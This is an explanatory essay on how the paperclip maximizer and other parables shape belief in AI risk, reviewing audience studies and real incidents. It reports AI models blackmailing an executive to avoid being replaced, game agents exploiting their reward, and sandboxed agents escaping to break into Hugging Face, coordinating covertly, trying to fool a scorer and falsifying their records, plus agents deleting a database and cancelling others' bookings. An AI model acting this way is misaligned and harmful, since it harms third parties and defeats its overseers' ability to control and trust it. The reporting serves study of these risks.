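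Some advocates looked for examples that sounded less fanciful. Patrick McDonald, in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, used the crows of Puy du Fou, a French theme park that trained birds to collect litter in return for food. A crow wants food, not a clean park, so it could just as well get its reward by pulling rubbish out of a bin. McDonald wanted to make the paperclip maximizer's assumptions clear with less "sci-fi-inflected confusion", not to replace it. His example explains well how pursuing a reward can fail to serve the reward's purpose, but a park keeper can always take away the food, so it doesn't show why anyone should fear extinction.

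*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a revised version of the story. In the usual telling, a man called John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get, and she takes him literally. The post objects that this makes Mary sound like an evil genie who would have behaved if John had worded his request better. In the revised version, John asks for ten paperclips, or a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and Mary ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips because of some quirk in her design and training. This corrects the misunderstanding about wording but makes Mary's behaviour look even more arbitrary, so a listener who already thought the story absurd will probably like this version less.

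Other advocates wrote detailed scenarios. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three other writers published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain as it develops increasingly capable AI. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario includes politicians, rival laboratories and a race with China, so nobody can complain that it leaves out how the machine gets its power. But it gave critics dates to dispute. By the time it came out, Kokotajlo himself thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027 for the central breakthrough.

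Critics can mock detailed scenarios as easily as the paperclip maximizer. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* retells the science writer Stuart Ritchie's scenario of an AI that does great harm without a body. In the retelling, paramilitary teams hunt for the villain's hoards, and rogue officers stand ready to destroy a random city with nuclear weapons. Readers learn only afterward that this is not the plot of an action thriller. The magazine admits to having "lightly embellished" Ritchie's version.

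A third approach is to do without a story. Alexander's basic case is that developers don't know how to give an AI specific goals, and that so far AI has been too weak for their mistakes to matter much. But it is quickly becoming more capable and may surpass people, who displaced other animals by being cleverer. He thought the best reply was that this argument chains together many uncertain steps, which might take a century. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that the main danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever has it, and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, rather than a machine that escapes control. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* also separates the concern from the example.

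### Coxon's difficulty

Coxon's warning of September 2026 did not mention paperclips. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's copy of the post showed 24.1 million views, so a warning can attract wide attention without a story about a machine. Readers may have been interested in Coxon himself, a 27-year-old who had just quit his job. Philip Ball offered another explanation, that the post was a final straw for people already uneasy about the pace of AI.

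People then asked Coxon how it would happen. The Associated Press reported that he said he needed to "work on" explaining this, and that "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Emily Forlini (2026), in the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, faulted him for not telling people what to do about it. The two gaps are related, because a listener who can't picture the harm has trouble judging which measures would prevent it.

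Yet a speaker who does give a specific story runs into a different problem. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1 percent chance. The chance of some catastrophe is then 20 percent. If the speaker describes only one of them, a critic can truthfully say that it is 99 percent likely not to happen, which may reassure the audience. If she gives only the total, she states the danger correctly but gives the audience nothing to picture. She could describe all 20, but few people would listen to the end.

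The critic has a fair complaint too. If the speaker answers every flaw found in a scenario by dropping it and saying there are plenty of others, no objection can count against her. She owes the audience some reason to believe in the other 19. Yudkowsky has often given a reason based on chess, where a beginner can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. The parable of the ape god makes the same point from history. The redwood god demands to know where the rocket fuel comes from, and nobody could have told him two million years ago, but people did reach the Moon.

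These comparisons explain why somebody might be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but they don't establish that AI is such a case. Grandmasters have beaten many beginners, but in a game where the stronger player can use all his skill. The example of Hawking's cat shows that greater intelligence isn't always enough to prevail outside such a game.

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, *Chicago Sun-Times* columnist Neil Steinberg put the title's question to Google's Gemini chatbot. The first item in its answer was the paperclip maximizer, with the explanation that an AI would "neutralize" any people who got in its way. Steinberg responded, "Again, how?", since the story explains why an AI might kill people but not the method it would use.

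### Mockery and disbelief

Despite the ridicule, the critics' own accounts contain little evidence that the paperclip story has turned people against the argument. Cegłowski mocked the example, but he also had eleven other reasons for disbelief, and nothing suggests that he would have accepted the argument if Bostrom had written about vaccines. O'Connell never accepted the prediction, but the absurd example helped draw him to the subject.

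Some people accept the warning but dislike the storytelling. Transformer's *Book Review* said Yudkowsky and Soares's book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The LessWrong writer who rewrote the story of John and Mary thought the popular example was misleading because it made the danger seem too easy to fix.

*Will AI Kill Us All?*, a column in The American Conservative, attributes its writer's scepticism to a lifetime of earlier warnings rather than to anything about paperclips. As a child he hid under a school desk in drills for a Soviet attack, and later he heard warnings about nuclear winter and then climate change. He also asked an AI how it might cause human extinction, and became more worried because he found a few of its ideas "scarily plausible". Steinberg asked nearly the same question and used the details for jokes.

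Alexander's experience also counts against blaming the example. He complained that people raise bad objections even to the plain argument, such as that nothing can destroy humanity because nothing has done so before. If he is right, advocates who stop using the paperclip example will still face a good deal of scorn. But he was describing his opponents from memory, and may have remembered their worst objections.

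On the other side, Nielsen claimed that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and have therefore mistakenly dismissed the risk to human survival. But he was blaming the scenario itself, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about, and a better illustration wouldn't help somebody who finds that scenario incredible. Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, recommended the 2025 book to readers who had heard of an AI takeover "only through people scoffing at the idea". A memorable joke about paperclips might harm such readers' understanding, because they would hear it without the argument.

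The example can also help a sceptic state an objection. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Richard Hanania described himself as a complete novice on AI and took Bostrom's thought experiment as the starting point of the debate. His title makes the question of power easy to understand, since a machine built to use the whole Earth for paperclips would at some point have to defeat the Chinese Communist Party.

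None of these writers can say what they would have believed if they had never heard of the paperclip maximizer. To find out whether the example causes disbelief, someone would have to give similar groups of people the same argument, with and without the paperclips, and compare what they believed afterwards.

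## What studies of audiences show

Researchers have tested how people respond to headlines, plain arguments, articles and a public talk about the dangers of AI. None of those experiments tested the paperclip maximizer, King Midas or the sorcerer's apprentice on its own, so the results are only indirect evidence about the three stories. They do show how much a short text can affect people, and that different reactions to the same text don't always change in the same way.

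Comprehension, plausibility and concern are worth distinguishing. A listener comprehends the danger if she can explain why the machine does harm and can recognise the same problem in a new case. Plausibility is how likely she thinks the harm is, and concern is how much it troubles her. O'Connell, for example, understood the paperclip story but never found it plausible. Someone who thinks the story is about robots that hate their masters may be very concerned without having understood it. Another listener may understand and accept the argument but feel little concern because she doesn't expect such a machine for two hundred years.

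### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that vivid scenarios draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, a scholar in the arts and humanities said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell "wonderful stories" about advanced AI. The scholar added that the stories make advanced AI easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

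Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, each with the opening lines of the article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every group that read them.

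The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The larger effect is 7 percent of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the effect was 0.31 points, about 3 percent of the range. That result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

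The same headlines did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which was not quite statistically significant after correction. In the third, they rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds about equal in impact, which suggests they may not have taken the catastrophes literally.

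Hoes and Gilardi separated capability, likelihood and impact because the question in their first experiment had blurred them. They had asked people how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but a person can believe that a machine could do something and be sure that it never will. The paperclip story can cause the same confusion because it describes what a machine would do if somebody built it.

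The experiments did not test whether anyone understood why AI might escape control, and they used headlines, which are a poor substitute for stories with a plot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts them as evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract individual readers, but notes that such warnings could still affect which research gets funded, which experts are heard and what regulators attend to.

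### Ten arguments and a decoy

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested arguments with little story in them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

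In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24 percent. In an earlier round of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The earlier round was small, but it may be closer to ordinary life, because people who hear a story in the press or at a dinner table usually hear an objection within minutes.

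One of the eleven texts was a decoy that argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, but third at being compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People who call an argument compelling may mean that it is well put, or that they agree with something in it. A speaker who hears that her paperclip story was compelling therefore learns little about what her audience now believes.

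AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls the argument closest to the paperclip maximizer "competent non-aligned agents". According to this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to achieve them. It did moderately well, as did the "second species" argument, which compares people with orangutans. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did better than both.

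The appeal to expert opinion did worst. One reader of the results suggested that this was because the argument mentioned an expert estimate of 5 percent. Most participants had started with a higher estimate (the median was 11 percent), so the experts' figure may have reassured them. If so, the same figure could frighten people who had never considered the danger.

AI Impacts called the work a "small and scrappy poll", and the ranking deserves little weight. If the 500 people were spread evenly over eleven texts, about 45 read each one, and for a typical argument roughly 9 of them raised their estimates and 7 lowered theirs. A few different answers could have changed the order. The answer format also affected the results, since participants who chose from a set of ranges gave much lower probabilities than those who typed a number.

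### A frightening packet and a talk at Harvard

Longer warnings seem to have larger effects, but the studies that report these effects have weaker designs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the answers are if opinions changed than if they didn't, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

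The study had no comparison group that read something else, so it could compare readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about society was the same before and after reading, but everyone answered one set of questions about safety testing before reading and a different set afterwards, so part of that change may come from the different questions. The result was inconclusive for readers' views on whether people will lose control of AI, the subject closest to the paperclip story.

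The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, written with or without humanlike language. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the results favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, including those of who is responsible when AI does harm. So saying that an AI "decides to amass" paperclips may not mislead readers much through the verb alone. But that version of the story also leaves out the programmers' mistake, and the study did not test changes of that kind, because Hou and colleagues kept the substance of their texts the same.

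In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

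| How much they had heard about the risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers probably moved most because the others had heard the case before. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people. Attendees had chosen to come to a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about half the audience didn't complete both surveys, and Soares, the speaker, is an author of the study. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what he hoped for. Even if the session did change their minds, the survey can't separate the effect of any parable or analogy from the effects of the argument, the replies to objections or his manner.

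### From concern to action

Campaigners want people to act, and a message that raises concern may not achieve that. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to learn which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages in each.

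Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who believe the risk of extinction is real but want campaigners to talk about nearer harms. They argue that people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a machine takeover.

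A comparison of this kind always puts one theme last, even if every message makes people more willing to act. So the result does not conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential headlines raised one kind of concern. It also isn't evidence for or against storytelling. One mental-health message had some elements of a story, about someone whose AI therapist was good until it made them doubt what was real, and it did badly enough to lower the result for its whole theme. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme of a message mattered more than its style.

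A story can make a danger feel closer without changing what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found this in two studies of dangers other than AI, in which Americans wrote a story about their own future with help from an AI system. In one study, with 1,007 participants, the story was about cuts in science funding that delayed the writer's medical appointment. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the AI system to write about something unrelated.

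Compared with the expert's story, the personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The personal story's effect on support for the policy differed more, at 0.16 standard deviations in the first study and 0.54 in the second, so measuring only closeness would have made it seem equally effective in both. Part of the difference in support may come from the questions, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced a two-item measure of support with a longer one in the second study.

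The expert's story is the better comparison for the paperclip maximizer, because everybody read the same text. Subtracting one reported effect from another gives a rough estimate of the story's effect relative to unrelated writing. It made the risk seem closer by about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations but changed support for the policy by only −0.06 and 0.13. If stories about AI have similar effects, people may remember the paperclip example vividly without changing how they vote.

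### The pictures people already have

People who hear these stories already have their own images of AI. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and kept 11,790 answers. They used software to help sort nearly all of these into 20 groups. The largest were a tool and a brain, at about 10 percent each, followed by a search engine, an assistant and a robot. None of the 20 groups is a paperclip machine, a King Midas or a sorcerer's apprentice.

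The survey asked how AI works, though, so someone who knows the paperclip story well might still answer "a calculator". Genies, wizards and fortune-tellers together made up 4 percent of answers. Respondents who chose the genie mostly stressed its apparently magical powers, although one wrote that a genie can create both good and bad things. Another 1 percent named characters from folklore, including a fairy godmother who is there to help with whatever you need. Wiener used the genie as a warning, but a speaker who mentions one today may remind some listeners of a kind helper. During the survey period, the metaphors also became warmer and more humanlike, with more friends and teachers and fewer computers.

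Cheng and colleagues cite experiments on crime to show why this matters. People who read about crime as a virus infecting a city favoured rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast preying on the city favoured punishment. Sociologists expect this kind of effect when a claims-maker assigns a problem to a familiar class. In a 2023 literature review, "AI is Like…", Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and AI, collected more than fifty analogies for AI and argued that they can influence how policymakers define the problem and which existing laws they think apply. Such a review can show that officials reason with analogies, but it can't measure what they would have decided without them.

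Trippenbach and colleagues report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77 percent that somebody would use it to stir up political chaos. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews polls going back to 2018 and finds that people worried most about jobs, privacy and loss of control.

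In several polls, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. According to Kestin and Soares, 70 percent of American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet when people name the most important problems without prompting, AI comes well below war, climate change and unemployment. Agreement with a prewritten statement is weak evidence of concern. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a related complaint about AI Impacts' survey of researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part because many questions already assumed such a risk.

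### Experts and the word for it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he invited. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence, the argument behind the paperclip maximizer, well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all, which its table contradicts.) Even so, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, so many of them apparently accept something like the idea without being familiar with the term.

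Experts who knew the term were a little less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risk. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the literature. It could equally be that people who are already worried seek it out. His sample also included safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the rest.

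Field's survey also includes the closest thing to a test of the Midas story. He randomly gave each expert one of four readings, including an excerpt from Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The full essay compares a badly specified objective to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Field doesn't reproduce the excerpt, so his experts may never have seen that sentence. The experts found Russell's arguments more convincing than the other readings, which included a dramatic near-future scenario and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly, but only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large change.

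### An experiment on the stories themselves

Researchers could test the stories directly with existing methods. They would write one argument, with the four premises about goals, means, training and power, and randomly assign readers to four versions of equal length. One would illustrate the argument with the paperclip maximizer, one with King Midas and one with a real incident. The fourth would have no story and would use the space to explain the premises, as a speaker who left out the story could. The sorcerer's apprentice could be a fifth version. Each story would need several wordings so that the results didn't depend on one particular text.

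Readers would first estimate how likely the conclusion and each premise are to be true. If the paperclip story shows the premises about goals and means but obscures those about training and power, it should make only the first two more plausible. Readers would then rate their concern and say who was at fault and what should be done. Giving them the chance to donate part of their fee to a relevant charity would test whether their concern led to action.

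Questions about comprehension should come last, because respondents learn the answers from them. Asking people whether they understood, as AI Impacts did, isn't enough. A better question would describe a new case, such as a hospital system that shortens its waiting list by deleting patients, and ask whether the cause was malice, a breakdown or a badly chosen measure. A second case would describe a system that was given a good measure but learned some other goal in training. Readers of the Midas version should do well on the first case and worse on the second.

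The same people would answer the questions again four weeks later and retell what they had read. They might remember the story after forgetting the argument it illustrated, and their retellings would show whether they still remembered a mistake in the machine's goals or only an order to make paperclips.

The number of readers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each version needs about

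2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 readers.

If 30 percent of participants drop out before the second survey, each version must start with 560 people, or 2,240 across all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for each of their experiments. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

If readers of the paperclip story did better on the new cases but gave lower probabilities than readers with no story, the paperclips would have made the argument clearer but easier to dismiss. If readers of a story were more concerned but gave worse answers, the story would have frightened them about the wrong thing. The results for the real incident are harder to interpret, because the incident is evidence as well as illustration. To separate the two effects, the researchers could tell every group about the incident in one dry sentence and give only one group the full account.

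Paid participants read to the end, but someone who finds the paperclip story in a newspaper can stop after the first line. The researchers could therefore show another group only the opening sentences of each version and record who chooses to read on. The paperclip opening might put off some readers and attract others.

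## Real incidents as the new standard examples

In 2023, reporters looking for a real case of AI turning on people had only a colonel's hypothetical example of a drone. By autumn 2026, they had real cases with dates, victims and investigators' reports. Researchers had already been collecting smaller cases for years, the best known of which involved a boat.

### The boat race

In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, described an experiment with a video game called CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions) by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things out and learns to repeat whatever raises its score. They assumed that a high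 score would mean a good race.

According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. OpenAI called this "harmless and amusing" in a game, but warned that developers often have to use an imperfect proxy for what they want, and that the results are sometimes dangerous.

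AI researchers call this behaviour specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The paper introduces the idea with King Midas, then turns to real cases, of which Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people judged by video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera.

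Krakovna and colleagues argued that such mistakes matter more as AI improves. A poor learning algorithm might never discover that it can flip the block, so its behavior would be closer to what the designers wanted. They also pointed out that the same inventiveness produces good results when the objective is right, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts.

The boat became a teaching example, much like the paperclip maximizer. Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025) asks students what the boat implies for driverless cars and resource management. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, also lists the boat. It classes the case as a post-deployment risk, although the agent only played a game.

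Its details have changed a little in the retelling. In OpenAI's account, the researchers adopted the game's own score. Krakovna and colleagues describe a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, which is an extra reward that designers give an agent for steps toward the goal. The accounts therefore differ on whether the researchers trusted somebody else's measure or chose a bad one themselves.

A sceptic can accept the whole account of the boat and still not worry, because the failure is obvious to anyone who watches the video and the researchers can end the game.

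### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that fall between a story and an incident, because the AI models were real but the company, the emails and the victim were made up. Anthropic told each model that it was Alex, an agent that handled a firm's email, and in the main experiment gave it the goal of serving American interests. The model could learn from the emails that the firm was adopting a more global outlook and would replace Alex that day with a system that shared the new aims. It could also learn that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

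Most of the 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, each in 96 percent of runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, GPT-4o in 15 percent and Qwen3-235B in 9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the standard prompt, but did in 12 percent of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

The researchers had deliberately made blackmail look like the only way out. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

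In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Their examples included these tests. They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that much of the signing looked like an attempt to get food or tickles.

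Summerfield and colleagues thought that AI researchers were repeating the old mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often without a proper comparison condition or a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and by describing models with words like "willing" and "pretending". The blackmail story ruled out other solutions and put the model under heavy pressure, so it showed that models can behave badly but gave little evidence of how often they would. They also suggested that a model's behavior often seems menacing because of the cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver between the two, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

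They said that they weren't dismissing the danger, and wanted better methods because they took it seriously.

Anthropic had already answered some of this criticism in its report. The company built artificial scenarios to find problems before they caused harm, and it left only one harmful way out so that it could count the same act in every model and compare the rates. It also included a comparison condition in which the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, and no model misbehaved. The blackmail tests are therefore better evidence than an anecdote about a swan, but the criticism that the setting was contrived still holds.

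A calculation shows what the tests leave open. Each rate came from 100 runs, so 96 percent is a fairly precise figure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 90 to 98 percent. But the chance that a model in ordinary use blackmails someone is

(chance of meeting such a situation) × (chance of blackmail in that situation).

The tests measured the second factor. The product is about equal to the share of assignments that put a model in Alex's position, whether that is one in ten million or one in a thousand. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios were unlikely, but expected similar ones to become more common as companies gave AI more work.

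In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described attempts by Anthropic researchers to train away the behaviour seen in the tests. Anthropic thinks Claude learned it from internet text, most likely including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026). As a remedy, the company wrote new fiction for training, in which AI characters in similar difficulties behave well and explain why (The Next Web, 2026). By May 2026, every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the test.

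If Anthropic is right, stories about dangerous AI helped produce the behaviour that people then cited as a real example of the danger. The zero result is encouraging about blackmail in this kind of test, but it is weaker evidence about anything else. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), Claude hacked the systems of four companies in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

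The incident that commentators cited most in the autumn of 2026 began as another test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find and use a weakness in software and retrieve a "flag", data proving it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and the company's own systems.

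OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI, to examine what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness the agent had to use didn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

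The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they got each flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it. A few agents directed hundreds of others, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing.

Meanwhile, agents had got out onto the internet and found passwords and other credentials that people had accidentally exposed. Some belonged to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents used these credentials to break into the company's systems. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level control of some systems, reached limited internal data and copied four private collections of code.

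METR disagrees with most early accounts about the agents' motive. Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no answer. Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents did look for solutions, while others looked for credentials and infrastructure that all the agents could use.

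As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because it would help with the cheating and because they tended to help what they called their peers. They also tampered with records of their own actions, and METR found false outputs in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Almost all of this was to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt says agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Summerfield and colleagues would urge caution about words such as "want" and "recognised", which are shorthand here for what the agents wrote and did.

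The report lists the investigation's limits. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and could not query the research model. They had to rely on AI systems that often made mistakes for much of the reading. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The researchers also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it.

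### Genies, mops and an obedient broom

*AIs as Modern Genies*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan (2026), discusses the attack alongside two much smaller incidents. In April, an agent ran into a problem during a routine job at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In a case reported in August, another agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

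The gym case is easy to follow because the user's meaning is obvious. He wanted a place if one came free, or perhaps for the agent to ask the receptionist. He probably wouldn't have thought to add that the agent must not throw anyone else out.

Schneier and Raghavan compare the agents to genies that grant wishes literally, and count King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the golem of Prague as genie stories too. They add Tithonus, who in Greek myth receives immortality without youth and withers for ever. They think the old stories warn against hubris, the belief that a person can command the world by describing what he wants. With AI, they say, the wish comes true faster and fewer people have to agree to it first.

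They propose to measure the problem with a "genie coefficient", which is how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In its simplest form, it could be the share of completed tasks that an agent did in a way its user would have refused. Suppose one agent completes 90 errands out of 100, 18 of them in unacceptable ways, and another completes 80, 2 of them in unacceptable ways. The first has a coefficient of 18 ÷ 90 = 0.20 and the second has 2 ÷ 80 = 0.025. The first agent would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, even though the second completed more errands acceptably (78 versus 72).

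This would be useful to a buyer, but somebody has to decide what each user would have refused, and people find that judgment hard to write down. The simple version also gives a stolen gym place the same weight as a hacked company. If a developer trained agents to lower their coefficient, it would become another proxy, which the agents might learn to game.

The comparison with genies fits the gym booking best. Schneier and Raghavan write that the AI completed its task in all three incidents, but in METR's account the agents that attacked Hugging Face never found a general way past the scorer, and many of their tasks were impossible. They also hadn't taken an order too literally, since they wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. An agent that deletes a database while trying to get past an obstacle seems to have made a mistake, because the deletion doesn't fulfil the request,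 however it was worded.

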